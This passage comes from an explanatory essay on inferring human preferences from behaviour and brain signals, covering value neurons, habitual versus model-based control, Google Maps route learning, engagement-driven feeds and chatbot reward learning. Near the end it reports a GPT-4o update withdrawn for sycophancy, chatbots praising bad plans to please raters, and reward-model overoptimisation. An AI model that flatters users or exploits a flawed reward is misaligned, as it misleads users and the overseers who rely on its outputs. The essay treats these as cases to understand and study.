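Some value signals also shift with context. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999) in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think most findings fit this pattern, although Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported evidence of stable responses.

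One possible mechanism is divisive normalisation, in which the activity of nearby neurons scales down each neuron's response. A simple version is

response to option i = vᵢ / (σ + Σ vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the option's value, the sum runs over all the options, and σ is a constant. Suppose A is worth 12, B is worth 10 and σ is 8. The responses are 0.40 and 0.33. Adding a third option worth 10 reduces them to 0.30 and 0.25, so the gap between A and B shrinks by a quarter. If people choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 30, they pick A over B 88% of the time before the change and 82% afterwards. An observer who ignored normalisation would infer that A had become less attractive. Perkins and Rich cite evidence for this mechanism in two brain regions, but note that others could produce similar signals.

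Neurons also adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron can fire up to 30 times a second. If offers of apple juice go up to three drops, it fires ten times a second for each drop, and if offers later go up to six drops, it fires only five times a second for each. A monkey that compared raw firing rates would then care half as much about apple juice, but *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) found that changing the range did not change monkeys' preferences. Some later stage must correct for the adjustment. A system that read the neurons without knowing this correction would get the monkey's exchange rate wrong, even though the neurons carry the right information.

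Sripada argues that people's choices can shift while their values stay the same. Suppose an employer likes candidate A for personality and candidate B for work ethic, and attends to each quality half the time, so each candidate wins half the time. If a third candidate, S, is added who is almost identical to A, then A and S split the occasions when the employer attends to personality. B still wins 50% of the time, but A now wins about 25%. The Boltzmann formula implies that adding S should leave the odds between A and B unchanged, so an observer using it would infer that the employer had come to prefer B. In Sripada's model, only the planner is more complicated, because it has to include what the employer attends to.

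### Several controllers in one brain

Many neuroscientists think that more than one system controls behaviour. A model-based controller works out what each action will lead to. A model-free or habitual controller favours actions that have led to reward before, without representing why. A Pavlovian controller produces fixed responses, such as approaching food. In an experiment by Hershberger (1986), a food cup moved away from chicks at twice their speed when they ran towards it, and came to them if they walked away. The chicks mostly kept running towards it. They clearly wanted the food, but running towards it was close to the worst way to get it.

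The standard evidence for a mixture in people comes from a task that Daw and colleagues introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). A person picks one of two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to one of two further choices and sometimes to the other. The second choice may win money, and the chances of winning change slowly.

Suppose a red bus goes to the harbour 70% of the time and to the market 30% of the time, and a blue bus does the reverse. You think you have a 60% chance of winning at the best stall at the harbour and a 40% chance at the best one at the market. You take the red bus, end up at the market and win. A model-based controller raises its estimate for the market, say to 70%. The chance of winning is now 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63 with the red bus and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67 with the blue bus, so it favours the blue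 bus. A model-free controller learns only that taking the red bus was followed by a win, so it favours the red bus again.

| Last journey | Model-free controller | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| Usual destination, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual destination, no win | Change | Change |
| Unusual destination, win | Repeat | Change |
| Unusual destination, no win | Change | Repeat |

People's choices fell between the two patterns, and Daw and colleagues described them with a weighted average of model-based and model-free values. Signals in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, also reflected both kinds of value.

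Feher da Silva and Hare disputed this interpretation in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They showed that people who use only model-based learning but misunderstand the task can appear to mix it with model-free learning. For example, someone might think the red bus itself brings luck. Participants given clearer instructions, set in a story, made almost entirely model-based choices.

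The two readings require different additions to a human model. Under the mixture, the model needs a second, model-free set of values and a weight for combining the two sets. That takes only a few lines of code, but the model-free values depend on everything the person has tried and how it turned out, so an observer needs to know the person's history as well as their present situation. Under Feher da Silva and Hare's reading, one planner is enough, but the observer has to work out which of many possible false beliefs the person holds. The remedies also differ, since a timetable would help someone who is wrong about the buses but might do little for someone who takes the red bus out of habit.

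The 2020 result weakens the best-known evidence for a mixture in people. It does not show that habits are rare, because habits have little chance to form in a short task with clear instructions. The mouse experiments on action errors are separate evidence for a controller that repeats actions. Peysakhovich also relates his two-system planner to this division. Its system 1 is model-free and learns that doughnuts are delicious, but not that they spoil a diet.

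If the brain has several controllers, it needs a way to decide between them. Sripada proposes that it assigns values to the controllers themselves. Suppose a model-based controller values one option at 12 and another at 4, while a habit favours the second without giving it a value. The brain cannot compare these outputs directly, but it can compare how accurate each controller has been and how much effort it has taken. Sripada cites experiments by Kool and colleagues in which people relied more on model-based planning when the stakes were higher, except where planning brought no extra accuracy. If this is right, a designer could calculate the weight on each controller from the benefit and effort of using it, instead of fitting the weights separately for every situation. Resource rationality would allow a similar calculation for planning depth.

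### What fits in a genome

Some of this machinery is inborn, and the genome limits how much. A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes.

Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) compares this figure with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each has 10¹⁴ connections. It takes about 37 bits to pick one neuron out of 10¹¹, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Zador calls this limit on what the genome can specify a genomic bottleneck.

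| What the number measures | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Part of the genome that natural selection preserves | 64 megabytes |
| Whole genome | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Centaur's parameters | 140 gigabytes |
| One bit for every connection in a brain | 12,500 gigabytes |
| List of every connection | 460,000 gigabytes |

Short rules can still produce capable networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Koulakov and colleagues trained small artificial networks to generate the connections of much larger ones. Without any training of their own, the large networks could perform almost as well as ordinary trained networks, although their description was orders of magnitude shorter than a list of their connections.

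The limit of 0.8 gigabytes on inborn rewards and planning is probably far too high. Rands and colleagues (2014) estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, or some 64 megabytes, which also includes the instructions for building the rest of the body.

Like any description length, the figure also depends on the language in which the description is written. A genome is a program that runs on a living cell, so a programmer without a cell would also have to supply the relevant chemistry. The genome is also not divided into a reward function and a planner. A readable account of what people innately want could be longer than the DNA responsible for it.

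The size of the genome does not limit what people can learn to value. A gene could in principle make children like the food that the people around them eat. That rule is short, but the tastes it leads to depend on where the child grows up. If each connection stored just one bit, a brain could hold about 16,000 times as much information as the genome. Nobody knows how much of that capacity is used for values.

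### Are innate values simple?

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay propose starting from what people share with other mammals. Neuroscientists such as Jaak Panksepp have described emotional systems common to mammals, including fear, play, care for the young and distress at separation. Sarma and Hay suggest viewing human values as these systems combined with human intelligence and thousands of years of culture. The proposal would give a learning system a starting point that researchers can study in animals, but intelligence and culture may account for most of the detail in human values.

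In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. He argues that the learning system, which includes the cortex, makes up about 96% of the brain and learns from scratch during life. The much smaller steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and sends signals that train the rest. On this view, the inborn reward function is fairly compact, and the learning system develops adult values from it over a lifetime. The brain may not divide this cleanly, since several of the experiments above show signals that mix reward with beliefs and movement.

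Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex and that no short principle generates them. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a future shaped by nearly all human values except the dislike of boredom. Such a future might contain one excellent experience, repeated for ever. A list of most of what people care about could therefore leave out something essential.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose people have a thousand separate innate desires, and each takes a thousand bits to specify. The full description would be a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which would fit into the preserved part of the genome about 500 times. It would still be far too long and intricate for anyone to guess. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about how badly things can go if a description is slightly wrong, and a limit on the description's length does not address that.

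A compact steering system would not give a designer a shortcut to one person's preferences either, because running it forward would require that person's life experiences as input. Its signals may also reward things the person rejects, because evolution selected those signals for their effect on reproduction. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar objection to treating biases as sensible responses to the environment in which humans evolved. That approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case".

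### Would seeing inside settle the question?

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the learner knows only a person's policy, so the theorem leaves open whether access to the brain would help. In his 2020 essay on learning human preferences, Armstrong distinguished between observing only behaviour, seeing the algorithm that produces it, and seeing the algorithm with its parts labelled as beliefs, preferences and so on. He argued that the labels are essential, because the algorithm alone does not show which part contains the preferences.

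This problem arises in research on value neurons, which scientists find by looking for activity that matches the values they have inferred from choices. For the commuter who takes the motorway out of habit, they would assign the motorway the higher value and look for neurons whose activity matches it. Hayden and Niv call a version of this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To show that a neuron tracks value and not just preference as expressed in choices, a researcher would need cases where the two differ, but has no independent measure of value to identify them.

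Hayden and Niv note that some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options and others fire less. An observer could not tell from firing rates alone whether the brain seeks or avoids what one group represents. They would also have to look at the animal's behaviour, or at how the signal reaches the muscles, and assume that animals generally move towards what they want. With that assumption, most of the absurd pairs in the simplicity theorem become hard to defend, because a brain that visibly predicts and compares rewards does not look like a planner that ignores them.

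Access to the brain could therefore reduce the number of labels a system needs. Suppose recordings showed that a circuit like the one in the mouse experiments was choosing the commuter's road regardless of reward. Someone willing to assume that this circuit's output does not count as a preference could then set aside all the commuter's habits at once, without labelling each action. If a map of the brain had 200 regions, marking each one as relevant to preferences or not would take only 200 bits. But single neurons often mix several kinds of information, so labels for whole regions would be crude.

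The labels would also be hard to agree on. The psychologist Kent Berridge and others have found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. People with an addiction can want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Better recordings could show how strongly each system responds, and perhaps how each affects behaviour. But someone would still have to decide whether a person's preferences are what they want, what they enjoy, or what they say they would choose if the craving stopped.

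## Systems in use that infer preferences from behaviour

Millions of people use products that infer what they want from what they do. Most of these systems use a very simple model of human planning and put nearly all their complexity into the reward function. How well this works depends on how reliably people act on their preferences in a given setting.

### Routes in Google Maps

Christiano thought a simple error model might be good enough for driving from one place to another. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, tried such a model on about 110 million recorded trips. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of IRL. In their model, Barnes and colleagues treat 200 million road segments as the states and the turns between them as the actions. Each segment has a reward of zero or less, so adding a segment to a route never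 raises its total reward.

In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) paired reward functions of different sizes with several planners. The simplest reward function had 3,900 adjustable numbers, applied to features such as travel time, distance and road type. The largest combined a neural network with a separate number for every road segment, about 360 million numbers in all. In one planner, travellers always take the best route. The others were Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann planner, Ziebart's maximum-entropy planner, and a new one that considers all routes for the first few steps and then assumes the best route from there. Barnes says the new planner was inspired by how people plan the next hour in detail and the next five years only roughly.

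The table shows how often the suggested route exactly matched the one a driver took, in tests covering nine cities.

| Human model | Reward function with 3,900 numbers | Reward function with 360 million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best route | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Detailed planning at first, then the best route | 45.5% | 50.3% |

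Allowing for some randomness adds about three percentage points, and the larger reward function adds between four and five. Switching among the three noisy planners changes the result by less than half a percentage point. The researchers call the new planner's lead statistically significant, but they use a looser threshold than usual (p < 0.122). The new planner has a clearer advantage in speed, training 70% faster than the maximum-entropy planner.

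The earlier system chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the best system raised the share of exact matches for driving from 43% to 50%. This relative increase is the lower end of the reported 16–24% improvement in "route quality". The upper end is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which worldwide data were not available.

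The improvement was in agreement with people's behaviour, which does not always mean better routes for them. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so many of them were probably following its directions. When someone takes a route because the app suggests it, or commutes by it out of habit, that is only weak evidence that they prefer it.

Some of the 360 million numbers clearly do not represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large bonus for it, which compensated for the error in the map. The learned rewards can also compensate for errors in the model of the drivers, for example if it assumes they know that a bridge has reopened when they don't. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system learns some rewards that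 do not reflect what travellers want.

Route choice suits a simple model of human planning unusually well. Travellers enter their destination, so the system does not have to infer their goal. Most of them choose sensible routes, and an occasional wrong turn matters little among millions of trips. The learned rewards also carry over to new destinations. A table of what to do on every road for every possible destination would need about 200 million times as many entries as a table of rewards.

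However, the rewards describe the typical traveller in a region, and a model trained in one region did worse in others. The researchers suggest personalising the rewards next, but one person's trips would provide far less data for averaging out that person's mistakes.

### When engagement counts as wanting

A social media platform has to decide what to show people who have not said what they want to see. Most platforms predict what each user will engage with, for example by clicking, replying or watching to the end, and show more of it. This relies on a model of human behaviour in which people engage with what they want to see.

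Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even if the platform cares only about its users' happiness. Their model divides the user into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, much as Peysakhovich's does. After each post, system 2 still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the post hooks system 1 and the user goes on to the next one automatically. A post is worth v to system 2 on average until system 2 has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Every post also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. This gives

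expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants, and the second covers the part it doesn't. If the expected value is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away. The table gives examples with W = 1.

| Content | q | p | v | Posts per session | Value to the user |
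|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder to stop, but also better | 0.8 | 1/2 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |

Sessions in the second and third rows are twice as long as before, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart. But the change in the second row doubles the value of a visit, while the change in the third reduces it to zero. If the content in the third row became any harder to stop, the user would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a value of zero. The last row shows why a platform should not simply remove everything that appeals to system 1.

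This human model is very small and uses only three numbers to describe the content. But session length is only one number, so the platform needs other evidence, such as surveys. Kleinberg and colleagues, like Peysakhovich, assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones.

### What users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

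| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How users feel about the other political side | −0.17 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. It failed mainly for political tweets, where anger gives people a reason to respond to tweets they would rather not see.

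The researchers also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets per user by stated preference. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool was small, and the algorithm had already chosen about half of it, so a platform with more posts to choose from might get a different result.

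Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the kind of engagement that causes the problem. They compared the personal values of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with those in posts the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

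Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. For Democrats, the correlation was 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts, but −0.07 for replies, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other interaction counted as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. A slightly better human model, in which a reply can mean disagreement, might therefore help a lot. The researchers have not causally tested whether disagreement explains the result for replies, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

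Stated values are an imperfect standard too. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that users control by stating their values in a survey or by setting a slider between −1 and 1 for each value. It points out that people may not want their feeds to match their values. For example, someone who values caring for others may use social media mainly for jokes. When a person's choices and statements conflict, a platform's designers, like behavioural welfare economists, have to decide which evidence to discard.

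People's statements are most useful when they contain information the platform lacks. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. For 551 of these guesses, the member later rated the film.

| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
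|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders trained by the researchers | 0.54–0.59 | 64–67% |

The trained recommenders had learned from up to 33 million ratings, but adding the member's guess to all the machine predictions still reduced the squared error by 26%. A guess might influence the later rating, so the researchers looked at films that members had rated years earlier and later reported as unseen. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.67, but the machines predicted the ratings of these older, heavily rated films as well as the members did, or better. The main sample is also selective, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

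Asking users directly yields little data because they rarely answer. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of about three million prompts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms now predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings. Engagement data still dominates because there is much more of it. Ziv Epstein, quoted by Stanford University (2026), adds that engagement is easy to measure.

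### Comparisons between answers

Developers of chatbots do ask people directly. They show a rater two answers to the same request and record which one the rater prefers. They then usually fit a reward function r to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

and train the chatbot to produce answers with a high reward. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of r. As in Google Maps, the reward function can be a network with billions of parameters, while the human model takes one line.

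*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and others, 2017) made the human model slightly more realistic by assuming a 10% chance that the rater chooses at random. Suppose one answer is better by 8. Under the plain formula, a rater picks the worse one about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a single careless click would count as strong evidence against the better answer. With the 10% assumption, the chance of picking the worse one rises to about 5%, so a single click is much weaker evidence.

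The formula also assumes that all raters share one reward function and that they judge only what they are shown. Researchers have tried relaxing both assumptions.

*Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studied people comparing short clips of behaviour. The usual model predicts their preferences by adding up the rewards within each clip. Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives three steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives three steps away. Both clips total −3, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

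Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, or how much worse the behaviour is than the best available. The first clip's regret is 0. The second leaves the van eight steps away, for a total cost of 11 instead of 5, so its regret is 6. The model therefore predicts people will prefer the first clip 99.8% of the time. In a simple delivery game, the regret model predicted people's preferences better and led to better-performing rewards. But the model assumes raters know what the best behaviour would have been.

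Regret and reward give the same prediction for two complete answers to one request, because regret compares both answers with the same best possible answer, whose value cancels out. The choice between regret and reward matters more when raters judge part of a long task, such as an assistant's first few steps in planning a trip.

Differences between raters are a problem even for single answers. Suppose a chatbot suggests a recipe with peanuts. Nine raters in ten value it 1 more than the alternative, but the tenth is allergic and values it 20 less. On average, raters value it 1.1 less. However, they will choose it about 66% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward 0.65 higher than the alternative.

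Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information like the allergy "hidden context". They prove that the standard method in effect ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, which can hide a minority's strong objection. Their alternative learns a range of possible rewards for each answer, and a wide range can be a sign of missing context. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the system used the ranges cautiously, it was less likely to favour harmful answers to requests designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. For the recipe alone, no method could find the problem in the pooled choices, because a mild preference shared by everyone would also produce 66%, so recording who made each choice would help more.

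*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a value curve borrowed from prospect theory and needs only a good or bad label for each answer. The curve flattens for large gains and losses, and designers can give bad answers more weight than good ones. KTO matched or outperformed a standard method based on comparisons for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This does not show that raters follow prospect theory, because the flat parts of the curve also reduce the influence of extreme examples, some of which may be mislabelled.

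In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, rewarded answers in mathematics and code that passed automatic checks, which requires no model of a rater, but they still used learned human preferences for more general requests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that year because the model had become too flattering. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may approve of flattery in the moment without wanting an adviser who flatters them, so even a deliberate rating can mislead a system in the way a click can.

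### What language models know about people

Language models such as Centaur may already contain the detailed human model that earlier researchers struggled to write. Matthew Barnett makes a related argument about values in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, had stressed how hard human values are to specify. Barnett argues that a usable approximation is not that hard to specify, because GPT-4 could follow instructions and answer everyday moral questions sensibly. He does not claim MIRI expected that AI systems would never understand human values.

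Critics replied that MIRI had mainly worried about how to make a system care about human values, and that a system can know them without caring about them. Failed predictions tend to correct a system's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that is slightly wrong. Barnett accepts the distinction between knowing and caring, but claims that specifying the values was also supposed to be hard and has become much easier.

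On the narrower question of the human model, he seems largely right. The model is still enormous, but a designer no longer has to write it. In the invented example used to illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture, a sensible account of a person was 1,000 bits longer than an absurd one. Someone who already has a language model can ask it "Which of these actions would most people call a mistake?" in only 448 bits, and the answer would supply many normative assumptions at once. Given a description of Alice's unfinished paper, a language model would probably suggest procrastination before indifference.

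General knowledge about people does not reveal what a particular person wants, though. A language model could list habit as one reason for taking the motorway, but it couldn't identify which of the three commuters it was observing. In the social media studies, Milli and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of the tweets led to much the same results as readers' judgements, and Epstein and colleagues used a language model to label the values in posts. Both teams still had to ask the users what they valued or wanted to see. The MovieLens recommenders, which were not language models, also lacked information that members had about themselves.

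A language model also cannot settle disagreements about what counts as a mistake. It can explain different interpretations of why someone buys a lottery ticket, but a system that acts for the buyer has to choose one. If it copies the most common judgement, it will also copy common errors, such as those people make when predicting a patient's wishes. A chatbot trained on human ratings may also call a user's bad plan sensible because its training rewarded answers that raters liked.

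Approximate knowledge can also fail when a system optimises against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one learned reward function in place of human preferences and trained others to imitate it. Optimising a language model to score well on an imitation first raised the model's score on the original, then lowered it. The imitations were accurate enough for ordinary answers, but optimisation favoured unusual answers that the imitations overrated. A language model that judges everyday cases well may likewise be wrong about the unusual ones that a powerful optimiser would find.
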